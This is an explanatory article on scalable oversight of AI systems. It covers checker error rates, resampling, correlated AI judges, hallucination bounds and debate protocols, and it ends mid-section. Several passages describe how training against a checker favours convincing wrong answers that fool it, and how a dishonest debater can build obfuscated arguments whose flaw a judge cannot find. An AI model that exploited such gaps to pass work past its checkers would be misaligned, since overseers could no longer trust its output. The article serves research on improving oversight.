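# Overseeing AI where convincing wrong answers outnumber right ones

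## What overseers check, from recalled facts to research claims

Oversight of an AI system means judging its work well enough to train it, correct it or decide whether to rely on it. The most relevant systems here are language models, which learn to write from large amounts of text. Their answers now range from birthdays to proofs of previously unproved theorems. Often the overseer knows too little about the subject to judge an answer confidently. Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods that aim to let a weaker overseer judge the work of a more capable system.

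How much work an overseer must do to judge an answer depends on the kind of answer. A recalled date, a forty-step derivation and a claimed new theorem can all be written in the same fluent prose, but checking them takes very different work.

### A date, a derivation and a theorem

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. For any one person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and a wrong date looks no different from the right one. An overseer with a record of the birthday can check the answer in seconds and needs no skill to do it, but an overseer without one can't tell whether the answer is right by thinking about it.

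A derivation is different because most of what the checker needs is on the page. But a model can reason wrongly and still reach the right final answer, and a proof has no final number to look up, so someone has to follow every step. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained graders check 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, written by three leading models of the time. Grading the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes a step. At that rate, a forty-step solution would take nearly eleven hours to check, and these graders had the official solutions beside them. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. Under that rule, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

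A claimed new theorem has no official solution to check against either. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, at most n^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for some fixed ε above zero. A checker who consulted the literature would have found that most experts believed the conjecture, and might well have rejected a correct disproof.

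Experts settled the matter by reading the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shortened proof and reflections by each of the nine authors. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check the argument because he knew the relevant number theory, and he needed little time to convince himself. Timothy Gowers, one of the best-known mathematicians alive, wrote that he lacked the background for a detailed assessment. Victor Wang thought the check had gone smoothly partly because the whole argument fits in a few pages, and suspected that people would have been less willing to check a longer one in detail.

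A famous problem attracts such readers, but most claims don't. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes dozens of AI-generated proofs on sites such as the Erdős problems database. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters have said they are not qualified to do so. Proofs are also a fairly easy case among research claims, since experts who put in the time reliably agree on whether a proof works. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call tasks like checking a proof crisp, and contrast them with fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, where reasonable experts may disagree.

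### The checker and its two error rates

A checker is a person, model or program that accepts or rejects answers. Its false acceptance rate, a, is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts, and its false rejection rate, r, is the fraction of right answers it rejects. The base rate, p, is the fraction of submitted answers that are right.

These three numbers determine how far anyone can trust an accepted answer:

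$$\text{fraction of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)a}$$

The top line is the right answers that get through. The bottom line adds the wrong ones that get through with them.

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, and it reviews 10,000 answers. If half are right, it accepts 4,750 right answers and 500 wrong ones, so about 90% of what it accepts is right. If only 1% are right, it accepts 95 right answers and 990 wrong ones, and the figure drops to about 9%. The checker's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second batch has 99 wrong answers for every right one.

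Where experts read whatever the checker lets through, the same arithmetic gives their workload. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give the average number of accepted answers that need expert reading for each right answer retained:

$$1+\frac{(1-p)a}{p(1-r)}$$

This is the reciprocal of the previous formula. It is about 1.1 when half the answers are right and about 11 when 1% are. If each reading took two and a half hours, the average per solution in *Hard2Verify*, one right answer would take more than 28 hours of expert time in the 1% case.

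Nie and colleagues argue that accuracy, the fraction of all decisions that are correct, is a misleading measure of a checker when right answers are rare, because a checker can score well by rejecting everything. At p = 1%, rejecting everything is 99% accurate but finds no right answers, while the checker in the example is only 90% accurate but keeps 95 of the 100 right answers. They prefer to cap the false rejection rate at a low value and then minimize the false acceptance rate, which is also the aim of the checking method they test.

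The formula confirms that when right answers are rare, reducing false acceptance raises the trustworthy fraction more than reducing false rejection. At p = 1%, a checker that never rejected a right answer but still accepted 10% of wrong ones would raise the trustworthy fraction only from 8.8% to 9.2%. Raising it to 90% would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 10% to about 0.1%. Low false rejection still matters because right answers that are rejected are lost if nobody reads the rejected pile.

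Adding a second checker is an obvious remedy. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, the two make mistakes independently, and an answer must pass both. The combined false acceptance rate is then 1%, and even at p = 1% nearly half of the accepted answers are right. But if both checkers accept the same wrong answers, the second catches nothing that the first missed. Correlated errors are mistakes that checkers tend to make together, or that a checker shares with the system it checks. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, gives the example of a flawed lemma that the proposing model and the checking model both accept.

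The rate a is also an average over whichever wrong answers come in, so a value measured on clumsy mistakes may be far too low for subtle ones.

### What different papers mean by "positive"

Readers who go from these formulas to the literature should check what each paper means by "false positive" and "false negative", because two papers published two months apart give the same mistake opposite names. *QED* (2026) describes a system in which one part writes proofs and another checks them, and it calls a wrong proof that the checker accepts a false positive. *Theorist Toolbox* calls a flawed claim that goes undetected a false negative, and uses "false positive" for an unfounded objection to a claim.

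The confusion arises because some researchers count a valid answer as the positive case, while others count a found error as positive. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which used a model to look for mistakes in published AI papers, counts found errors. Work of this kind usually reports recall, the fraction of real errors that the checker finds, and precision, the fraction of reported errors that are real. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) adds another usage, defining "false-positive rate" as the share of a reviewer's reports that are wrong.

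| Source | Term in the source | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | false negative rate | r |
| Nie and colleagues | true negative rate | 1 − a |
| Pandit and colleagues | true positive rate | 1 − r |
| Pandit and colleagues | true negative rate | 1 − a |
| *QED* | false positive | one false acceptance |
| *Theorist Toolbox* | false positive | an unfounded objection, which may lead to a false rejection |
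| *Theorist Toolbox* | false negative | one false acceptance |
| Bianchi and colleagues | false positive | a reported error that is not real |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | false-positive rate | 1 − precision |

Precision and recall don't convert directly into the acceptance rates r and a, because they are calculated over individual errors, while r and a are calculated over whole answers. To use an error-finder as a checker, someone must decide which reported errors are serious enough to reject an answer. Bianchi and colleagues' model reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers it read, though most of the mistakes were minor. Rejecting every paper with a reported mistake would have excluded nearly all of them, including many whose main results stand.

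Small counts need similar care. The checker in *QED* accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with it on all 17. That is a good record, but a short one. If one in six of the proofs that such a checker accepts were wrong, it would still get 17 in a row right about one time in twenty. Calculating its false acceptance rate would also require knowing how many of the 214 proofs were wrong, and calculating its false rejection rate would require someone to read the 197 it rejected.

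### How rare right answers are, and how hard to tell apart

To say that convincing wrong answers outnumber right ones is to say two things at once: that right answers are scarce, and that wrong ones are hard to distinguish from them. The first formula pulls these apart if one rewrites it as odds:

$$\frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{wrong answers accepted}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-r}{a}$$

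Scarcity enters only through p/(1−p). The difficulty of telling enters only through (1−r)/a, which is 9.5 for the checker in the worked example.

Right answers can be extremely rare without making the checker's job hard. The Jacobian conjecture held that any polynomial map that is invertible near every point is invertible as a whole. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a July 2026 post on his blog What's new, Tao explained why the counterexample that the AI model Fable helped to find looks like a miracle. It uses polynomials of degree seven in three variables. For it to work, 1,299 coefficients must all vanish, but a general polynomial of that kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. Checking it takes only a short calculation, which confirms that a determinant equals −2 everywhere and that three different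 points map to the same point. For answers like this, p may be close to zero, but so are a and r.

Right answers can also be common but hard to identify. About half of all guesses about whether some obscure person was born before noon will be right, but a checker without the birth record can't tell which. Its (1−r)/a is 1, so its verdicts are worthless. With the record, the ratio becomes enormous. The difficulty of checking therefore depends on both the answer and the checker, which is why the same proof could be quick for Litt to check but out of reach for Gowers.

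Research claims can be bad on both counts, and usually nobody knows how bad, because p is hard to observe. Melanie Matchett Wood, another member of the Alon and colleagues group, pointed out that we can't learn from the unit distance result how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She also expects that, in many cases, convincing people that it has a proof will be easier for AI than finding a correct one.

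Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, partly removed the selection that Wood describes. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI's models, which proposed a proof or a counterexample for 125. A fresh instance of the same model then reviewed each proposal, and 84% passed. No expert checked the proposals, so the share that were right is unknown, and it can't be calculated from the pass rate alone. If the reviewer rejected 5% of right proposals (r) and accepted 10% of wrong ones (a), about 87% of the proposals would be right. If it accepted 80% of wrong ones, with r unchanged, about 27% would be.

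It is unclear whether some of those proposals should count as right. A few counterexamples refuted the conjecture as written using a degenerate object, such as a graph with a single point, which the people who posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude. These counterexamples pass a check of the literal statement, but a checker who considers its purpose may reject them.

Most attempts to do better than an unaided checker fall into three families. Process supervision trains a model by grading each step of its written reasoning, whereas outcome supervision grades only the final answer. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. Formal verification means writing a claim and its proof in a language, usually Lean, that lets a computer check every step. As Tao puts it, the proof's correctness then no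 longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

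## Why errors compound and selection favours convincing mistakes

The share of right answers, p, and the false acceptance rate, a, are not fixed properties of a model or a checker. Longer derivations tend to lower p. Keeping only answers that pass the checker, or training a model on them, removes the mistakes the checker catches and leaves the ones it misses. Four probability arguments explain these effects, and a theorem links a model's rate of false statements to how well it can tell valid statements from invalid ones.

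### Compounding

Suppose a derivation has N steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε regardless of the others, and the answer is correct only if every step is. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the chance of a correct answer as (1−ε)^N. With 99% reliability per step, a hundred steps are all correct about 37% of the time, and five hundred steps less than 1% of the time. Small changes in ε matter a lot. With 99.9% reliability per step, a hundred steps are all correct about 90% of the time.

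In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this argument to predict that language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, were doomed to fail on long outputs. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply that errors are not independent or equally likely at every token. In the studies they review, only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and a mistake at one of these tends to cause more mistakes in the text that follows, so errors cluster.

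Clustering makes a large difference. Suppose a model misreads one problem in ten and gets 10% of the steps in that problem wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other nine. On average it gets 99% of steps right, yet 90% of its hundred-step derivations are entirely right. Arbuzov and colleagues' own formula counts only the key decisions, but nobody has yet measured all its quantities on a single benchmark, so it doesn't give a real rate of decline either.

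Reasoning models also go back and correct their work. If a second pass fixed 80% of the slips in the original case, where errors are independent, about 82% of derivations would end up right. But a model can correct only the mistakes it notices. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model's final accuracy fell by 40% on average when its first step was wrong. The drop was 33% even on easier questions, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain it.

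The same dispute has arisen over AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on a computer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. Later fits suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on, and Ord accepted this. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual data, success rates plotted against task length, can't establish that the risk falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per hour and half carry a constant 50%. The average risk still falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, because more of the high-risk attempts have already failed.

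Zhao addresses this by running the same task twice. For five leading models in an earlier data release from the evaluator METR, both runs succeeded more often than would be possible if the risk stayed steady or fell during a task. That might mean the risk rises, or just that human working time is a poor guide to difficulty. The result rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in METR's newer release it depends on how the human times were obtained.

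### Drawing answers until one passes

When a model fails at a hard problem, one can keep asking until an answer passes the checker. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that this can improve accuracy only up to a limit if the checker ever accepts wrong answers. On a given problem, each attempt is independent and has the same p, a and r, so an answer that passes after many attempts is no more likely to be right than one that passes on the first.

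Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let s be the chance that a single answer passes, p(1−r) + (1−p)a. If someone draws N answers and submits a random one of those that pass, then

$$P(\text{the submitted answer is right})=\frac{p(1-r)}{s}\times\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The first factor is the fraction of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

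The checker in the earlier example has a = 10% and r = 5%. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the chance of submitting a right answer is about 1% with one draw, 6% with ten, and 8.8% with a hundred, which is the ceiling. After a hundred draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer is right, but a 91% chance that the submitted one is wrong.

If the model can't solve the problem at all, only wrong answers can pass the checker, and with enough draws one will. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 10%), the chance that at least one passes in ten draws is 65%. If it accepts only 1%, the chance is still 63% in a hundred draws.

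When problems vary in difficulty, an answer that first passes the checker on a late attempt is less trustworthy than one that passes early, because the easy problems get solved first. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Llama finds 58% of the tasks easy and gets 87% of its attempts at them right, against 13% for the rest. The checker accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then right 84% of the time, compared with 42% for one that first passes on the third attempt and 38% for one that first passes on the fifth.

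Human grading shows the same trend. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experts re-examined mathematics answers that had passed an automatic checker. They found 28% of the answers wrong on problems that had taken two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two language models that regraded the answers found at most about half as many errors as the experts did.

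How many attempts to generate depends on how much harm a mistake does. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed HumanEval's standard tests and ran them on a much larger set of tests. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy for all four models in this experiment was to stop after at most five attempts, even if attempts are free.

The ceiling depends on the checker, though, and some checkers don't have one. If a is zero, as it should be when a computer checks every step of a formal proof, then anyone who keeps drawing will eventually get a right answer, provided the model can produce one. Picking the highest-scoring answer, rather than any that passes, can also help. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Iyengar found that selecting answers by a score that combined many automatic checkers gave a right answer 86% to 93% of the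 time, compared with about 81% for selection by AI judges. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than asking one judge once.

Using a stronger model raises p but may also raise a. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who reported that weaker models produce more false positives. But Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed. The two results are compatible because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

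That advantage disappears on problems where the stronger model is usually wrong too. If the check accepts every right answer and 31% of wrong ones (a = 31%), then 97% of accepted answers are right when the model is right 90% of the time (p = 90%), but only 3% are when p = 1%. On harder problems a may be lower, since GPT-4o's few mistakes on HumanEval may fall on the tasks with the weakest tests. For reward models, which are trained to predict a grader's scores, Iyengar found that the stronger of two models got more wrong answers past a fixed pass mark, but this effect went away when the pass mark was reset for each model.

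### Training against a checker

Resampling leaves the model as it was. Training on the checker's verdicts changes which answers the model produces, and so changes a itself.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers to some problem are right, 75% are wrong in ways the checker catches, and 5% are wrong in ways it misses. The checker never rejects a right answer. Training rewards accepted answers, and each round quadruples their probability relative to rejected ones.

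| Training rounds | Right | Wrong, caught | Wrong, missed | Accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 75% | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 46% | 43% | 11% | 57% | 21% |
| 2 | 67% | 16% | 17% | 84% | 52% |
| 3 | 76% | 4% | 19% | 96% | 81% |

Right answers and missed errors earn the same reward, so both become more common during training, and their ratio stays at four to one. Caught errors earn nothing and become rarer. The model improves from 20% right to 76%. But the same checker now accepts 81% of the model's wrong answers, up from 6%, so relying on the rate measured before training would be badly misleading.

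On a harder problem, where 1% of the model's answers start out right and 5% are wrong but accepted by the checker, the same training drives the acceptance rate towards 100% while only one answer in six is right. The share of right answers could be even lower, because a trick that fools the checker may work on many problems, whereas each right answer may take separate work. Training would then favour the trick. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and the argument applies equally to human graders.

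Overseers can collect the missed errors and retrain the checker on them, or keep a second, better check out of the reward. Both depend on someone finding errors that the first checker missed. A model may also learn that solving problems properly is the most reliable way to pass, which would improve the ratio of right answers to missed errors.

Rao and colleagues have some evidence that training on badly chosen passing answers does harm. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on pairs of passing and failing answers. Allowing up to 16 attempts per problem gave them about three times as many pairs as allowing two, but the resulting model averaged 20.7 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.7 for the two-attempt version and 17.9 for the untrained model. They blame lucky guesses, where broken reasoning reaches the right final answer. But they also show that learning from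 a model's rarest answers can destabilize training even when the checker is perfect, so the lower score doesn't clearly support either explanation.

### Checkers that err together

If an answer must pass two checkers with the same false acceptance rate, and their errors have correlation ρ, the combined rate is

$$a^2+\rho\,a(1-a)$$

With ρ = 0 this gives 1%, and with ρ = 1 it gives 10%, in which case the second checker adds nothing.

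*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ for AI judges that pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each picked correctly 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was ρ = 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The next table uses this correlation for two checkers with a = 10% and r = 5%, when 1% of answers are right.

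| Checkers | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 9% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 48% |
| Two, error correlation 0.56 | 6% | 13% |

Most of the second checker's benefit is gone. However, the 0.56 correlation comes from choosing between responses, and it could be higher or lower on hard proofs.

Other measurements also find that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices, and more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84%,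 below the best single model's 91%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier work and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once.

Asking the same checker again helps even less, since repetition averages out its random variation but not its consistent mistakes. Adding other judges can also fail if they make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong MATH-500 answers got past at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

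Correlation between models' errors varies a good deal with the subject and is rarely complete. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on 6 of 198 GPQA questions. Four of those six were genuine errors, and each came from a convention or rule of thumb the models shared, such as a standard way of reporting a chemical quantity.

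Less similar checkers can catch some of what a model misses. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading judges and small open ones. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured the probability one small model assigned to another's answer. On a broad knowledge test, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than the answering model's own uncertainty did, scoring 0.73 against 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But weaker checkers make more mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding five small open judges to six leading ones doubled the amount of independent evidence, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 92% of the time, slightly less than the 93% for the three strongest judges alone.

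### A lower bound on false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors.

The next step turns the model into a classifier. Half of the test statements come from the same distribution as the training text, and half are random picks from E. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model would write it with probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

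$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is how often the model writes an error, and err_iiv is how often the classifier is wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training on text keeps δ small.

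The proof considers the two ways the classifier can fail. If it labels an error valid, the model writes that error with probability above 1/|E|, which adds to the model's error rate. If it labels a valid statement an error, the model gives that statement a probability of no more than 1/|E|. If the model is calibrated, it writes statements below this threshold as often as the training text contains them. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each gets no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

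When the model answers questions, the correction term is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday question has two valid responses, the date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the correction is about half a percentage point. If the classifier were wrong 20% of the time and δ were zero, the model would give false dates at least 39% of the time. For a true-or-false question the correction is at least 1, so this bound is useless, though a separate theorem covers multiple choice. Long derivations have far more plausible wrong versions than right ones, so their correction is close to zero.

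For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the bound can be estimated from the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version that did not include questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that earlier bound has a correction that grows with the size of the training text, so the bound becomes vacuous when the text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable individual facts are.

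The theorem leaves room for AI systems that don't make things up. A system that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage answering "I don't know" because they give it the same zero as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average. They propose deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake, which makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds t. At t = 90%, a model would lose nine points for a mistake.

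The theorem also doesn't limit what an outside checker can do. Its classifier uses the model's own probabilities, and a person with a birth record or a program that checks proofs may do far better. The errors used to test the classifier are picked at random from E, and they may be much easier to spot than errors that survive selection.

All of these results except the estimate for patternless facts need measured rates as inputs. They can show that more draws won't raise accuracy above the limit set by the checker, or that a false acceptance rate measured before training may be far too low afterwards, but not how often a convincing AI-written proof is wrong. If each step is 99% reliable, a hundred-step derivation could be right 37% of the time or 90%, depending on how errors cluster, and we would have to grade actual derivations to find out which is closer.

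## What a weak judge can settle in theory

The checkers described so far read an answer and accept or reject it. A checker that can also question the system that produced the answer may do much better. Computer scientists call this arrangement an interactive proof. A verifier with little computing power questions an untrusted prover that has far more, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim.

### Questions that expose a false claim

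*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system claims that a conference schedule meets all its requirements, and the organiser checks one of them at random. Suppose there are 200 requirements. If the schedule breaks any of them, the check finds a broken requirement at least one time in 200, however persuasive the system is. This guarantee is weak, because to catch a single broken requirement 95% of the time, the organiser would have to check 190 of the 200.

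Better questions are likely to expose an error wherever it occurs. Zhang and colleagues also use a classic test for matrix multiplication. Suppose the system multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the product is C. Recomputing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the verifier can pick a random list v of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes about three million. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. A wrong C passes twenty such tests, each with a new random list, less than one time in a million.

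An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability, which caps the false rejection rate r. Soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability, which caps the false acceptance rate a. The cap on a is much more useful than a measured rate because it holds for every false claim and every prover, so training a model against such a verifier can't push a above the cap.

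### Debate as a search for the error

A second AI system can help the judge find an error. Suppose one system, Alice, states the sum of a million numbers, and another, Bob, says it is wrong. The judge can look up any number in the list but has no time to add them all.

Alice must now state the sum of each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half-sums is wrong. Bob picks one he says is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way. The disputed part shrinks from 1,000,000 numbers to 500,000, then 250,000, and after about twenty splits only one number is left, which the judge looks up. If Alice's total was wrong and Bob chose correctly each time, her value for that number is wrong and she loses. If her total was right, she can give true sums at every split, so Bob has no false sum to point to.

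The judge does only about twenty additions and one lookup because Bob chooses which half to check at each step. A judge who chose halves at random would find a single falsified number about one time in a million. But Bob can choose well only because he has added up the numbers himself.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the same halving to count prime numbers. There are more than 10^30 numbers with up to 100 binary digits, but a debate about how many of them are prime takes only about 100 splits and ends with one number to test.

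### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use two classes of yes-or-no questions from complexity theory to describe what debate can settle in general. Both definitions rely on polynomial growth, meaning growth no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a written proof that a judge can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, since a suitable colouring proves that it can. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible proof in turn, reusing the same memory. Theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes the question of whether the first player can force a win in a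 game of Go with a limited number of moves, but a written winning strategy might have to cover an astronomical number of replies.

A judge who reads a single argument can settle questions in NP. If two debaters take turns, Alice wins when she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge accepts:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\ H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

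Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer in a polynomial number of statements. For example, two perfect players can settle which side wins from a given Go position by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

The theory makes the demanding assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, so each finds a winning reply whenever one exists. It also assumes that the judge is an algorithm that applies its rules without error. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies. Their hopes for real debates rest on a separate claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

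Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, without a debate. But his method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody has one for human judgment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that Shamir's theorem fails once the computation can consult a black box, a source of answers whose workings the verifier can't see. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that the debate theorem still holds in that case. Much of the later work therefore looks for protocols that work when some steps are human judgments.

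### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter a great deal. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime anyway, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and much internet encryption relies on that being infeasible. Splitting the ranges further only repeats the problem.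 The debate about the sum avoided this problem because Bob could always tell which half was wrong.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is faulty. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of the same length. If the judge checks ten steps of the faulty argument at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten will be correct, so the check will rarely distinguish it from the sound one.

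Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool anyone, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found no such clue in the physics debates. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process with new subclaims. After many repetitions, the false assumptions are enough to support a wrong answer, and even the debater may not know which ones are false.

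Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and occasionally err. The debaters must be able to go through the whole argument with the computing power they have. Debate can still save the judge time, but it doesn't extend to all of PSPACE as promised. Barnes and Christiano add that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

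### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Since Bob can go through every step himself, Alice can't hide a mistake from him. The researchers call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

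That version assumes that humans always answer the same question the same way. To allow for disagreement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice state how likely a human is to say yes. In their example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out, saying there is a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the fraction who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

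The guarantee now also assumes that if the probability of each judgment changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. The number of ratings grows with K². For a chain of T judgments that must all be favourable, K is about T, so the debate would need more ratings than asking about every step. The method saves work only when K is well below the square root of T. Even with K = 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, although the constants in such proofs can often be improved.

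Alice must also be able to produce an argument humans could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that this may be infeasible even when the AI system's own reasoning is short, because the version humans can judge may be far longer. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

### Estimating where the error is

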